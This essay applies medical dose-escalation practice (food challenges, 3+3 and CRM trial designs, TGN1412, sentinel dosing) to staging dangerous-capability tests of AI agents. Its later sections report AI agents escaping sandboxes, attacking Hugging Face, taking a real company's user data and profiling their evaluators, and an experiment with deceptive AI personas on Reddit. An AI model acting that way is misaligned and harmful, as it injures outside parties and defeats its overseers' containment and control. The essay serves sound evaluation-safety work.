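In *The shift towards lower-risk oral food challenges* (2026), Sage, Kim and colleagues reviewed 590 challenges conducted at a children's hospital in British Columbia between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 155 (26%) were positive and 49 (8%) required epinephrine. Three of the 49 reactions reached the most severe grade.

Reaction rates elsewhere vary widely. Sage and colleagues cite a group of clinics where 14% of challenges were positive and 1% required epinephrine, and a study where the figures were 43% and 11%. In *Oral food challenge outcomes in a pediatric tertiary care center*, Abrams and Becker (2017) found that 33% of 313 challenges failed and that 19% of those failures, about 6% of all challenges, met the criteria for anaphylaxis. At the clinic described in *A Model for Consolidating High-Risk Allergy Procedures in Clinic*, staff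 gave epinephrine in 32 of 305 challenges, and no patient died. Deaths are very rare. When Bird and colleagues wrote, there had been one reported death in the United States in 45 years of testing.

Some of this variation probably comes from differences in who takes the test. At the British Columbia hospital, 15% of challenges required epinephrine between 2014 and 2017. The hospital then began sending more high-risk children straight to oral immunotherapy, in which a patient regularly eats small amounts of the food to weaken the allergy. Sage and colleagues think this explains part of the fall to 8%. So a low reaction rate may reflect a cautious choice of patients as much as a safe procedure.

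Allergists say that a patient tolerated a food if a diagnostic challenge caused no reaction. According to Venter and colleagues, this usually means the patient ate the equivalent of a normal serving without symptoms. The clinic observes the patient for at least one to two hours after the last dose and tells them to avoid the food for the rest of the day in case of a rare delayed reaction. A patient who passes could still react later to a larger meal, or to the same meal combined with exercise, a fever or a painkiller such as ibuprofen. The form of the food also matters, since most children who are allergic to milk or egg may tolerate it baked into a muffin but react when it is less well cooked.

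Clinicians run some challenges to find the amount that sets off a known allergy, and "tolerated" may then refer to much less than a serving. In either kind of challenge, the word doesn't mean that the test made the patient less sensitive. Immunotherapy is meant to produce that change, called acquired tolerance, which is a weaker reaction to the same exposure after repeated exposure. Only two of the 92 British Columbia challenges that followed a period of immunotherapy required epinephrine.

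### Dose escalation in cancer trials

An allergist wants to know how one patient reacts to a food. In a phase I trial, the first stage of testing a drug in people, researchers use a small number of patients to estimate how often a given dose would harm patients in general. They usually give the first patients a low dose and later patients higher ones.

The harm researchers count is called dose-limiting toxicity. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* defines it as an adverse event of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Researchers usually specify in advance which events will count.

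The maximum tolerated dose is the dose that researchers expect to cause serious side effects in a chosen proportion of patients. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, report that researchers often choose a proportion between 20% and 35%. A dose can therefore count as "tolerated" even if about a third of patients have a serious side effect. Accepting that risk makes more sense for the drugs the method was designed for, which were traditional cell-killing cancer drugs. According to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*, these drugs work better near the maximum tolerated dose, so too low a dose may deprive patients of some of the benefit.

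The term has other meanings too. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* notes that North American researchers use it for the dose they recommend for the next trial, while researchers elsewhere use it for the dose above that. In the allergy trial *ADP101 multifood oral immunotherapy for food-allergic patients*, it means the highest dose a participant tolerated in a food challenge, so it describes one person's result rather than a proportion of patients.

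### The 3+3 rule

Most phase I cancer trials have used a rule called 3+3. Researchers give three patients the same dose. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients receive the next dose up. If one of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at a dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, the researchers stop and declare the next lower dose the maximum tolerated dose.

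The rule is simple enough to calculate how often it makes a mistake. Let p be the true chance that a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity at a particular dose, and suppose that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance that a patient is unharmed is 1 − p, so the chance that all of the first three are unharmed is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one is harmed is 3p(1 − p)², where the 3 appears because it could be any one of the three. In that case the next three must all be unharmed, which again has a chance of (1 − p)³. Adding the two ways of passing gives:

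Chance of passing = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

| True toxicity rate (p) | Passes with the first three patients | Passes after three more | Total chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 18% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 20% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 15% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 5% | 17% |

A dose that seriously harms half of all patients passes about one time in six. The rule also wrongly rejects about 9% of doses that harm only one patient in ten. A trial that had to get through five such doses in a row would have a 39% chance of stopping at one of them.

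Researchers learn little from testing a dose on three patients. Even a dose that harms 63% of patients has a 5% chance of leaving the first three unharmed. Much of the protection comes from testing again at the next dose. The chance of passing both a dose that harms 30% of patients and a next dose that harms 50% is only about 8.5%. But the second test exposes more patients to an even more toxic dose.

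Wheeler and colleagues object that researchers using the 3+3 design base the next dose only on results at the current dose and never state what rate of harm they are aiming for. The dose they end up with may therefore have a true risk far from what doctors would consider acceptable.

### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method uses the results from every patient so far, at every dose, to choose the next dose. Before the trial, researchers set a target for the acceptable rate of dose-limiting toxicity, make their best guess of the rate at each dose, and choose a mathematical curve for how the risk rises with the dose. After each patient or small group, they fit the curve to the updated results. They then usually choose the dose with an estimated rate closest to the target, or, more cautiously, the closest that doesn't exceed it.

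In one of the simplest versions, the estimated rate at each dose is the original guess raised to a power that changes as results come in. In an invented example, the target rate of toxic reactions is 25%, and researchers guess that four doses have rates of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%. The power starts at 1, which leaves the guesses unchanged, so the third dose matches the target. If more patients than expected then have toxic reactions at the second dose, refitting the curve might lower the power to 0.8. The four estimates become 9%, 18%, 33% and 48%, and the second dose is now closest to the target. Results at one dose have changed the estimates for all four, including doses that nobody has received.

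As an added precaution, many researchers start below the dose they think is right. In the Viola trial, for leukaemia patients who had relapsed after a transplant, the researchers guessed that the fourth of seven doses was the maximum tolerated dose, but started at the third. Some researchers also refuse to skip untested doses when raising the dose. Love, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, stress that the model's suggested dose is only a guideline, although many doctors worry that they can't overrule it.

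Statisticians strongly prefer this approach. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes an "overwhelming consensus" among them that 3+3 is sub-optimal. Love and colleagues report that model-based designs find the intended dose more often and give fewer patients doses that are too high or too low. In one comparison, the method reached a recommended dose with a median of three to four fewer patients. Much of this evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers set the true toxicity rates and can therefore check whether a design found the right dose. These simulations leave out practical difficulties such as late results.

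Trial teams have been slow to adopt model-based designs. Only 1.6% of phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006 used them, rising to 6.4% by 2012 to 2014. Love and colleagues surveyed 200 people involved or interested in such trials, and 79 replied. Lack of training was the most common barrier (57%), followed by lead investigators' preference for 3+3 (53%). Some respondents who had tried other designs found them slow because each decision had to wait for up-to-date data.

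Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that trial teams may still use rules like 3+3 only because they are so easy to explain. That simplicity is useful when a doctor has to decide what to give a patient tomorrow. But a simple rule can still be wrong often, so a team that prefers 3+3 should at least work out its error rates before the first patient arrives.

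### TGN1412 and the first volunteer

In March 2006, researchers in Britain first gave humans TGN1412, an antibody meant to calm the immune system. *Sentinel Dosing*, a 2025 statement for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology by Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, describes the trial. Of the eight male volunteers, six were to receive the drug and two a placebo. The researchers started a new infusion every ten minutes, so the last volunteer would get his dose only 70 minutes after the first.

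The volunteers who received the drug soon developed severe headaches, fever and back pain. Their immune systems had released large amounts of signalling proteins, a reaction known as a cytokine storm, and their blood pressure fell. They needed intensive care, most of them for about a month and one for more than three months. Two years later, all of them had memory problems, and one had lost parts of his fingers to gangrene.

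The British regulator found no error in how the drug had been made or given, and called the reaction unpredictable. Bonate and colleagues write that most experts disagree, because the starting dose was high enough to occupy nearly all of the drug's targets in the body. A longer interval between volunteers would not have corrected the dose, so the first man to receive the drug would still have become gravely ill, but the researchers could have spared the other five.

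The British investigators recommended that future trials start at the lowest dose likely to have a measurable effect and leave an appropriate interval between volunteers. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advised researchers to give the drug to one volunteer in each group and observe that person for an adequate period before treating the others. This is called sentinel dosing. The agency did not fix the period, which depends on the drug, but researchers typically wait at least a day.

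Sentinel dosing is much better at limiting a common harm than at detecting a rare one. If a drug makes every recipient ill, as TGN1412 did, the problem appears in the first volunteer. If it makes one in ten ill, the chance of seeing the problem is 10% with one volunteer and about 47% with six. Serious harm in these trials is usually far rarer than that. Bonate and colleagues cite a study of 11,028 healthy participants at one company's research unit, of whom 34 had serious adverse events, only 11 of them related to the drug.

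Bonate and colleagues therefore argue against requiring a sentinel for every new drug. They would keep the precaution for drugs that work in a new way, become toxic suddenly as the dose rises, bind irreversibly or cause harm that doctors can't monitor. For other drugs, they say, it adds delay and cost, and a healthy sentinel may give researchers a false sense of security. One healthy volunteer doesn't prove that a dose is safe, but the precaution still serves its main purpose of limiting how many people a bad dose can harm. Whether that justifies delaying each group by a day or more depends on how well researchers understand the drug.

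### BIA 10-2474 and the decision to continue

Ten years after the TGN1412 trial, a volunteer died in a phase I trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug for nerve pain developed by the Portuguese company Bial. Volunteers in the affected group took 50 milligrams once a day, and the serious illnesses appeared only after five or six days. The researchers continued dosing after the first volunteer fell ill.

Observing a sentinel for one day would not have revealed this problem, because the harm took longer to develop. The harm also did not affect every volunteer who took the drug, so Bonate and colleagues consider it unclear whether any sentinel would have helped. A rule suspending all doses as soon as one volunteer became seriously ill would have been more useful. It would have prevented further doses while doctors looked for the cause, though it could not have undone the doses others had already taken.

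The EMA revised its guidance in 2017 and now advises using two sentinels in trials that include a placebo, one who receives the drug and one who receives the placebo. Researchers may keep using sentinels at higher doses, or introduce them there if warning signs appear. The EMA also says researchers should review all the available data from each group before giving anyone a higher dose. Bonate and colleagues note that the American and Japanese regulators have issued no equivalent guidance, although the American regulator seems to ask for sentinels in many trials anyway.

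Researchers running a trial usually want to finish it, and may be inclined to blame an illness on something other than the drug. Many larger trials therefore have an independent data monitoring board review the results as they accumulate. Its members are typically doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. They can see who received the drug and who received the placebo, which the researchers cannot, and they can recommend that the trial change, pause or stop. Small early trials often rely on a safety committee instead.

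A board can act only on what it has seen, and it may not meet for weeks, while the next dose may be due in the morning. Bedside staff therefore need the authority to withhold that dose themselves. The board can then decide whether the trial should resume.

### Four assumptions behind the designs

These designs share four assumptions that may not hold in tests of AI systems. One is that the only person at risk is the person being tested, and that the risk has been consented to. Before a food challenge, the patient, or a parent on a child's behalf, hears about the risk and agrees to it. Pregnancy is an exception because anaphylaxis could also harm the fetus. Bird and colleagues recommend postponing the challenge until after the pregnancy rather than trying to make it safe enough for both.

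Raising a dose in steps also depends on reactions appearing within a known time. Waiting two hours after the last dose of a food makes sense because most immediate allergic reactions appear within that time. Cancer researchers have traditionally counted dose-limiting toxicities during the first cycle of treatment. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* warns that patients take newer drugs that target particular molecules for longer, and that toxicity may appear later. Its suggested changes to the 3+3 trial design therefore include a longer counting period. If the observation period is too short, a dose can pass before the harm it causes appears.

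Researchers also assume that a higher dose is at least as risky as a lower one. The continual reassessment method builds this assumption into its model by using a curve of risk against dose that can only rise. The 3+3 design relies on it when returning to the next lower dose after a dose proves too toxic. Without this assumption, an uneventful low dose would be no reason to prefer a small increase to a large one, and lowering the dose would not necessarily make the patient safer.

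Finally, someone must be able to treat the harm once it appears. Food challenges come closest to meeting this condition, because epinephrine works quickly and the staff have it ready. Allergists are reluctant to test patients who take beta-blockers because those drugs can make epinephrine less effective. Doctors had no comparable remedy for TGN1412. They could support the volunteers' breathing and circulation in intensive care, but they couldn't remove the drug, and some of the damage was permanent.

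## Deciding whether to run the test at all

A developer can skip a dangerous test and treat the model as if it had the capability in question, just as an allergist can skip a food challenge and tell the patient to go on avoiding the food. Anyone planning an evaluation can therefore refuse a test, replace it with a milder one, or accept it and start planning the steps.

### Grounds for refusing

If a proposed test meets any exclusion criterion, evaluators reject it without weighing its benefits. This is rigid, but the people who estimate the benefits are often the people who want to run the test, sometimes with a release date a few weeks away, so their estimates may be biased. The criteria can concern the test, the setting, the model, the evaluator or the participants.

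Some tests do harm if the model succeeds. Suppose a team wants to find out whether a model can swing a local election by letting it try. If it succeeds, the town elects a mayor it would not otherwise have chosen. No precaution helps, because anything that prevented the harm would also prevent the result. The self-proliferation test that worried Shevlane and colleagues is also such a test if the agent has real money and can rent real servers.

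Evaluators should not run a test in a setting where the agent could reach real systems whose owners have not agreed to take part. For example, an agent asked to break into a fictional clinic might attack a real clinic with the same name if its machine is connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes one test that was online by mistake and another that was online by choice. Someone has to check the connection on the machine itself rather than rely on the plan.

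A model is too risky to test if nobody has tried the containment against anything as capable. If a sandbox has held every model for two years, that is only weak evidence that it will hold a new model that finds software flaws its predecessors missed. In *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Center for AI Safety expects capabilities to outpace model security efforts by default. After OpenAI's agents escaped, Anthropic decided to harden its own sandboxes too.

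Evaluators can't test the containment against a new model without putting the model inside it, which makes this criterion look circular, but human attackers can do part of the testing first. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, OpenAI now requires a simulated attack campaign before each training run of a frontier model. Evaluators can then make their first runs on machines disconnected from all other systems, so that a model that escapes the sandbox can't reach anything else.

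The evaluator's own security may be the weak point. A university group might receive a helpful-only model to test for weapons knowledge and share one password among six people, including a student who left in June. Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora* summarises a report on outside evaluators by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. Some of the largest risks RUSI found are ordinary ones, such as stolen credentials, access that nobody revokes properly, and users with more privileges than they need. RUSI proposes a matrix that sets each kind of access against each threat. This is more useful than a single verdict on an evaluator, because a group that can safely use a restricted interface may be unfit to hold a copy of the model.

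Evaluators should also turn away participants whom the test is likely to hurt, or who are likely to hurt others. A study of how well a model sells bad investments, for instance, should not admit someone with a gambling problem.

If a test would cause harm by succeeding, the refusal to run it is permanent. Otherwise a refusal can be temporary, like an allergist's decision to postpone a test until a patient's fever has passed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and reported that the higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

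### Weighing a test that no criterion excludes

A test is worth some risk only if its result could change what somebody does. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, discusses "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. A developer can apply the same idea to a single test by writing down what it will do after a success and after a failure, and not running the test if the two answers are the same.

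A milder test may make a riskier one unnecessary. Karnofsky's hardest tests, which he calls limit evals, include having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. These are expensive, so he suggests cheaper tests of abilities that a model would need in order to pass. A model that fails the cheap test will probably fail the hard one, provided that the cheap test measures something the hard one requires and the evaluators tried hard enough to bring the ability out. If a model passes even the limit eval, Karnofsky would have developers assume that it may well have the dangerous capability and act accordingly, so they would not need a riskier test to remove the remaining doubt.

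Evaluators also have to ask who would bear the harm and whether anyone could undo it. A company can restore a crashed server from a backup or change a stolen password, but nobody can take back medical records once strangers have copied them. The patients would also bear a risk they never agreed to.

This example uses invented numbers. A developer must choose between selling a new agent to everyone and selling it only to vetted customers. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent can break into a well-defended company. If it can, an open release will cause $40 million of damage on average. If it can't, restricting sales will waste $10 million. For simplicity, we assume that restricting sales prevents all the damage.

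Without a test, an open release has an expected loss of 0.3 × $40 million, or $12 million. Restriction has an expected loss of 0.7 × $10 million, or $7 million, so the developer restricts.

The developer could instead test the agent on a simulated network with no internet connection. Suppose a capable agent succeeds there 80% of the time and an incapable one never does. The developer restricts the agent if it succeeds and releases it openly if it fails. The only possible mistake is releasing a capable agent that failed, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The expected loss is 0.06 × $40 million, or $2.4 million.

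A live test, run on the open internet against a company that has agreed to it, always gives the right answer. But the agent has a 5% chance of damaging an outsider's server, which would cost $2 million, and a 0.5% chance of publishing a hospital group's patient records, which would cost $1 billion.

| Expected loss | No test | Offline test | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong release decision | $7.0m | $2.4m | $0 |
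| Repairable harm from the test | $0 | $0 | $0.1m |
| Irreversible harm from the test | $0 | $0 | $5.0m |
| Total | $7.0m | $2.4m | $5.1m |

The live test would easily be the best choice if it posed no risk to the hospital. The chance of harm is only 1 in 200, but it accounts for 98% of the live test's expected loss and makes the offline test the better option. The live test is still better than no test, so a developer that compared only those two would run it.

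The live test is the better choice only if the chance of the hospital disaster is below 0.23%, or about 1 in 435. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, evaluators would need about 1,300 comparable live tests without such a disaster, and each test would carry the risk of causing one. Removing the route to the harm, in this case the internet connection, is more practical than arguing about how unlikely the harm is.

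One objection to this kind of calculation is that anyone can block any test by imagining a large enough disaster. Evaluators should therefore ask for a plausible route from the test to the harm. For tests with live access, such a route is no longer difficult to describe, since one of Anthropic's agents took user data from a real company.

The developer can always restrict the agent and accept the $7 million loss, so even a perfect test can't save more than that. Raising the damage from an open release to $4 billion would not change this limit, but the possible harm from the test has no limit. Better information is worth more if restriction is unreliable, for example because a thief might copy the model.

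### Substitutes and what they lose

A simulated network can contain real software with real flaws, so it is a good place to learn whether an agent can find and exploit them. But it usually lacks a real company's suspicious staff and forgotten servers, which can distort the result in either direction. Many simulations would leave out an obstacle like the maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's incident, and this might make an agent look more capable. Leaving out old servers might make it look less capable, because it has fewer ways in.

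Evaluators can also test only part of an attack. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Writing such an attack is one part of breaking into a company. The narrow task did not make the test safe, because the agents reached the internet.

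For biology and other physical work, evaluators can replace dangerous materials with harmless ones. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend such proxy tasks for measuring "harmful capability uplift", which they define as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a model beyond what conventional tools allow. They acknowledge that proxy performance does not always predict performance on the real task.

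Their remedy is to score tasks on many dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and check whether results on a proxy predict results on other, similar safe tasks. They suggest, as an example, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. That is a modest standard, since up to three quarters of the variation in new results may remain unexplained. Researchers would also have to carry out the dangerous task to check whether the prediction holds for it.

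### A laboratory trial with harmless materials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS contrasts with a written exercise. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off.

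The five tasks together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. More of the group with the models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

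Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how the trial had gone, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

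Vaccaro and colleagues would express the main result as an uplift ratio, U, people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Here U is 5.2 divided by 6.6, or 0.79, and Hong and colleagues give an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. If a study finds no significant difference, they want researchers to show that any remaining effect is too small to matter.

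By that standard the trial is more reassuring than "no significant difference" suggests, because a fivefold uplift lies well outside the interval. It is much less informative about smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The ratio's denominator is zero when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But in a small study, everyone without AI could fail by chance. If 5% of unaided people can do a task, there is a 36% chance that all 20 members of a control group will fail.

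Hong and colleagues limited the danger mainly through their choice of materials. They used human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a harmless strain of *E. coli*, and a virus that doesn't cause disease and carries a gene that makes cells glow green. They also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that participants did not carry one project from start to finish. For example, the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task instead of having participants use the DNA they had assembled.

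These limits weaken what anyone can conclude from the trial. Participants never joined the steps into one project, obtained the materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simpler than the real work. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether a novice could complete such a project independently. It's also unclear whether the estimate of uplift is too high or too low. It could be too low if a model is especially helpful with ordering supplies, which the trial left out, or too high if a model is especially bad at working out why a long chain of steps has failed.

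The study also had weaknesses unrelated to safety. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models or better tools could help more.

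The planning figures also show how hard it is to predict a whole project from its parts. For the internet group, the researchers assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three central tasks. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the others, 13% of people would complete all three. The researchers expected people who were good at growing cells to be better at producing the virus too, which raised their estimate to 18.8%, but only 6.6% completed all three.

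Expert judgment exposes nobody to a dangerous task, but it was inaccurate here. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The second figure was five times the actual rate. Overestimates lead to unnecessary restrictions, which may be tolerable, but the next panel could underestimate the danger.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose using existing trials to work out how uplift changes with a model's benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores alone. Developers could then run new trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. This would be much quicker than a trial lasting months, but it needs many earlier trials, and few large ones exist.

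### Tests on people

An outside ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' protocol and every amendment to it. All participants were adults, gave written consent, and could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. The researchers excluded anyone who could not complete biosafety training or refused to follow the laboratory's rules. A separate advisory board, with experts in virology and national security, authorised publication of the results after considering the risks.

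The published entry criteria covered age, availability, English, laboratory experience and willingness to follow the rules, but not motives. That seems reasonable for separate exercises with harmless materials. But a study that taught novices a complete dangerous procedure would need to consider beforehand what they might do with it, because the researchers could not take the knowledge back.

Consent is harder in a persuasion study. People who know that a model will try to talk them into a particular false belief are likely to resist, which spoils the measurement. Researchers can instead ask participants to agree to a limited deception, telling them that they will talk to an AI, that some of what it says may be false, and that they will get a full explanation afterward. An ethics committee should judge whether the study needs even this much deception and whether the possible harm is small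 enough.

The debriefing, an explanation given after the test, should identify and correct each false claim and let participants withdraw their data. It should happen before they leave, because someone who has just come to doubt a medicine may act on that doubt the same evening. Some people keep a belief even after hearing that it was false, so researchers should avoid topics where a lasting false belief could injure someone, and exclude people for whom an otherwise mild topic is dangerous.

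Researchers at the University of Zurich did almost none of this in an experiment that became public in April 2025. Over about four months, they used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The users did not know they were arguing with an AI or taking part in an experiment. The AI accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. In a prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

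The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had finished. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic, and that they had checked the comments for harmful content. The first two points have some force, since people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. But checking a comment doesn't show who will read it. Because the researchers never enrolled anyone, they had no way to exclude a child, or a rape survivor whom a fabricated account of rape might distress.

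A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. Its non-binding advice was to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish, although a draft had claimed that the AI comments were several times as persuasive as human ones. A milder design was available, since, as the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without sending messages to its users. That design can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but consenting paid raters can still compare the arguments.

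### Whether tests should be offline by default

In October 2026, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking organisations to disconnect AI models with cyber-attack abilities from the internet by default. News reports put the number of signatories at more than 200 (NDTV, *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*), 463 from 34 countries (dpa-AFX, *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*) and, later, 499 (Infocom). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook.

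The signatories want organisations that develop, deploy or test such models to "initially default to air gapping", which means physically or logically separating computers from outside networks. They also propose an international body to set standards for safer ways of connecting models and to keep a record of containment failures that would eventually become public. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they blame some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and think better sandboxes and procedures could have prevented these.

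The main argument against testing offline is that it can make models look weaker than they are, as can other ways of making a test milder. An online agent can download a tool, read about a flaw discovered that morning or deceive an employee. If it fails offline because it can't do these things, a developer may release it with too few safeguards. Infocom reports that the signatories call balancing permitted actions and safety a major challenge.

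How much this matters depends on how often an offline test misses a capable agent. In the invented example above, the offline test missed one in five capable agents and was still the best choice. The live test would be better only if the offline test missed more than about 42%. Evaluators can reduce misses without connecting anything to the internet by putting the tools and documents an agent is likely to need on the practice network. Clubic reports that OpenAI now teaches its most advanced models to search and browse using stored copies of web pages, and that Anthropic has cut internet access from all its internal evaluations. Stored pages won't help measure how an agent deals with strangers in real time, but evaluators can test that with actors or staff who have agreed to take part.

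Strict isolation is also inconvenient. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Clubic, said that isolating the servers would practically require research teams to move into the data centres. OpenAI's compromise is to let researchers control experiments remotely while the models can access only the stored pages. A sufficiently capable agent could still escape through the researchers' connection, so evaluators who copy this arrangement need to test that connection as thoroughly as the sandbox.

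## Putting the steps in order

Evaluators who have accepted a test have at least eight settings to choose, and these have no common unit. Nobody can say whether adding ten agents is equivalent to adding ten hours, so evaluators can't just increase one measured quantity at each step, as an allergist does with the amount of food.

| Setting | Low | High | What a higher setting adds |
|---|---|---|---|
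| Model ability | An older model that evaluators know well | A new, more able model | Plans and attacks that nobody has seen before |
| Safeguards removed | None | Filters and refusal training | Harmful actions that nothing blocks |
| Tools | A text box | A command line, a browser and a scaffold | More ways to act |
| Network access | None | The open internet | More systems within the agent's reach |
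| Run length | Minutes | Days | Time to recover from a failure and try another route |
| Number of agents | One | Thousands | More chances of rare behaviour, and agents that can share discoveries |
| Contact with people | None | Strangers | Deception and distress |
| Realism of targets | Small practice programs | Copies of real systems | Attacks that also work outside the test |

Unlike the rest, model ability can't be set precisely. Evaluators can choose which model to test, but the test is how they find out how able it is. Their other choices also affect the result. AISI found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to be advancing. A step should therefore limit computing power as well as hours, because a faster model does more in an hour.

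### A sequence for one cyber evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a well-defended company. The sequence below has seven steps, and its numbers are invented. In every step, the agent has the same command line and no contact with people.

| Step | Model | Safeguards | Target | Longest run | Agents | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearsal | Older | Off | Single programs | 1 hour | 1 | None |
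| 2. Short tasks | New | On | Single programs | 1 hour | 1 | None |
| 3. Short tasks without safeguards | New | Off | Single programs | 1 hour | 1 | None |
| 4. Practice network | New | Off | Simulated company | 1 hour | 1 | None |
| 5. Long runs | New | Off | Simulated company | 48 hours | 1 | None |
| 6. Many agents | New | Off | Simulated company | 48 hours | 20 | None |
| 7. Approved addresses | New | Off | Simulated company | 48 hours | 1 | Three approved sites |

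Each step keeps the settings of an earlier step and raises only one of them. Step 7 goes back to a single agent, so it differs from step 5 only in its network access. At a gate between steps, evaluators decide whether the results justify going on.

In the rehearsal, evaluators tell the older model to break out of the sandbox, which tests whether the sandbox, the monitoring and the means of stopping a run work. An escape by the older model would be less dangerous than one by the new model because evaluators already know roughly what the older model can do. They repeat the rehearsal before any later step that changes the environment.

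AISI follows this practice, testing its containment with weaker models before stronger ones. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design, and it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

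A rehearsal can reveal a lot even with a modest agent. In an earlier exercise, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environments let OpenAI's and Anthropic's models onto the public internet. A rehearsal might also have revealed that open connection, since almost any agent told to look for a way online could have found it.

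But a weak model finds only the easy ways out of the sandbox. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox repeatedly with checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in training. A checkpoint is closer in ability to the finished model, so it tests the sandbox better but is more dangerous to use. OpenAI therefore wants a safety analysis first. Evaluators can start with the older model to find the obvious holes, then move to checkpoints.

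In step 2, the new model looks for flaws in small programs on a disconnected machine. Evaluators learn whether it knows the basic techniques and whether its filters work. This step adds the risk that the new model finds a way out of the sandbox that the older model missed.

Step 3 repeats the tasks without safeguards, so evaluators can see how many of the earlier failures were really refusals. The agent may now write working attacks that the filters would have blocked, which remain in the logs. If the agent acts out of scope, only the sandbox prevents harm. A careful team might split this into two steps, removing the filters first and then the refusal training.

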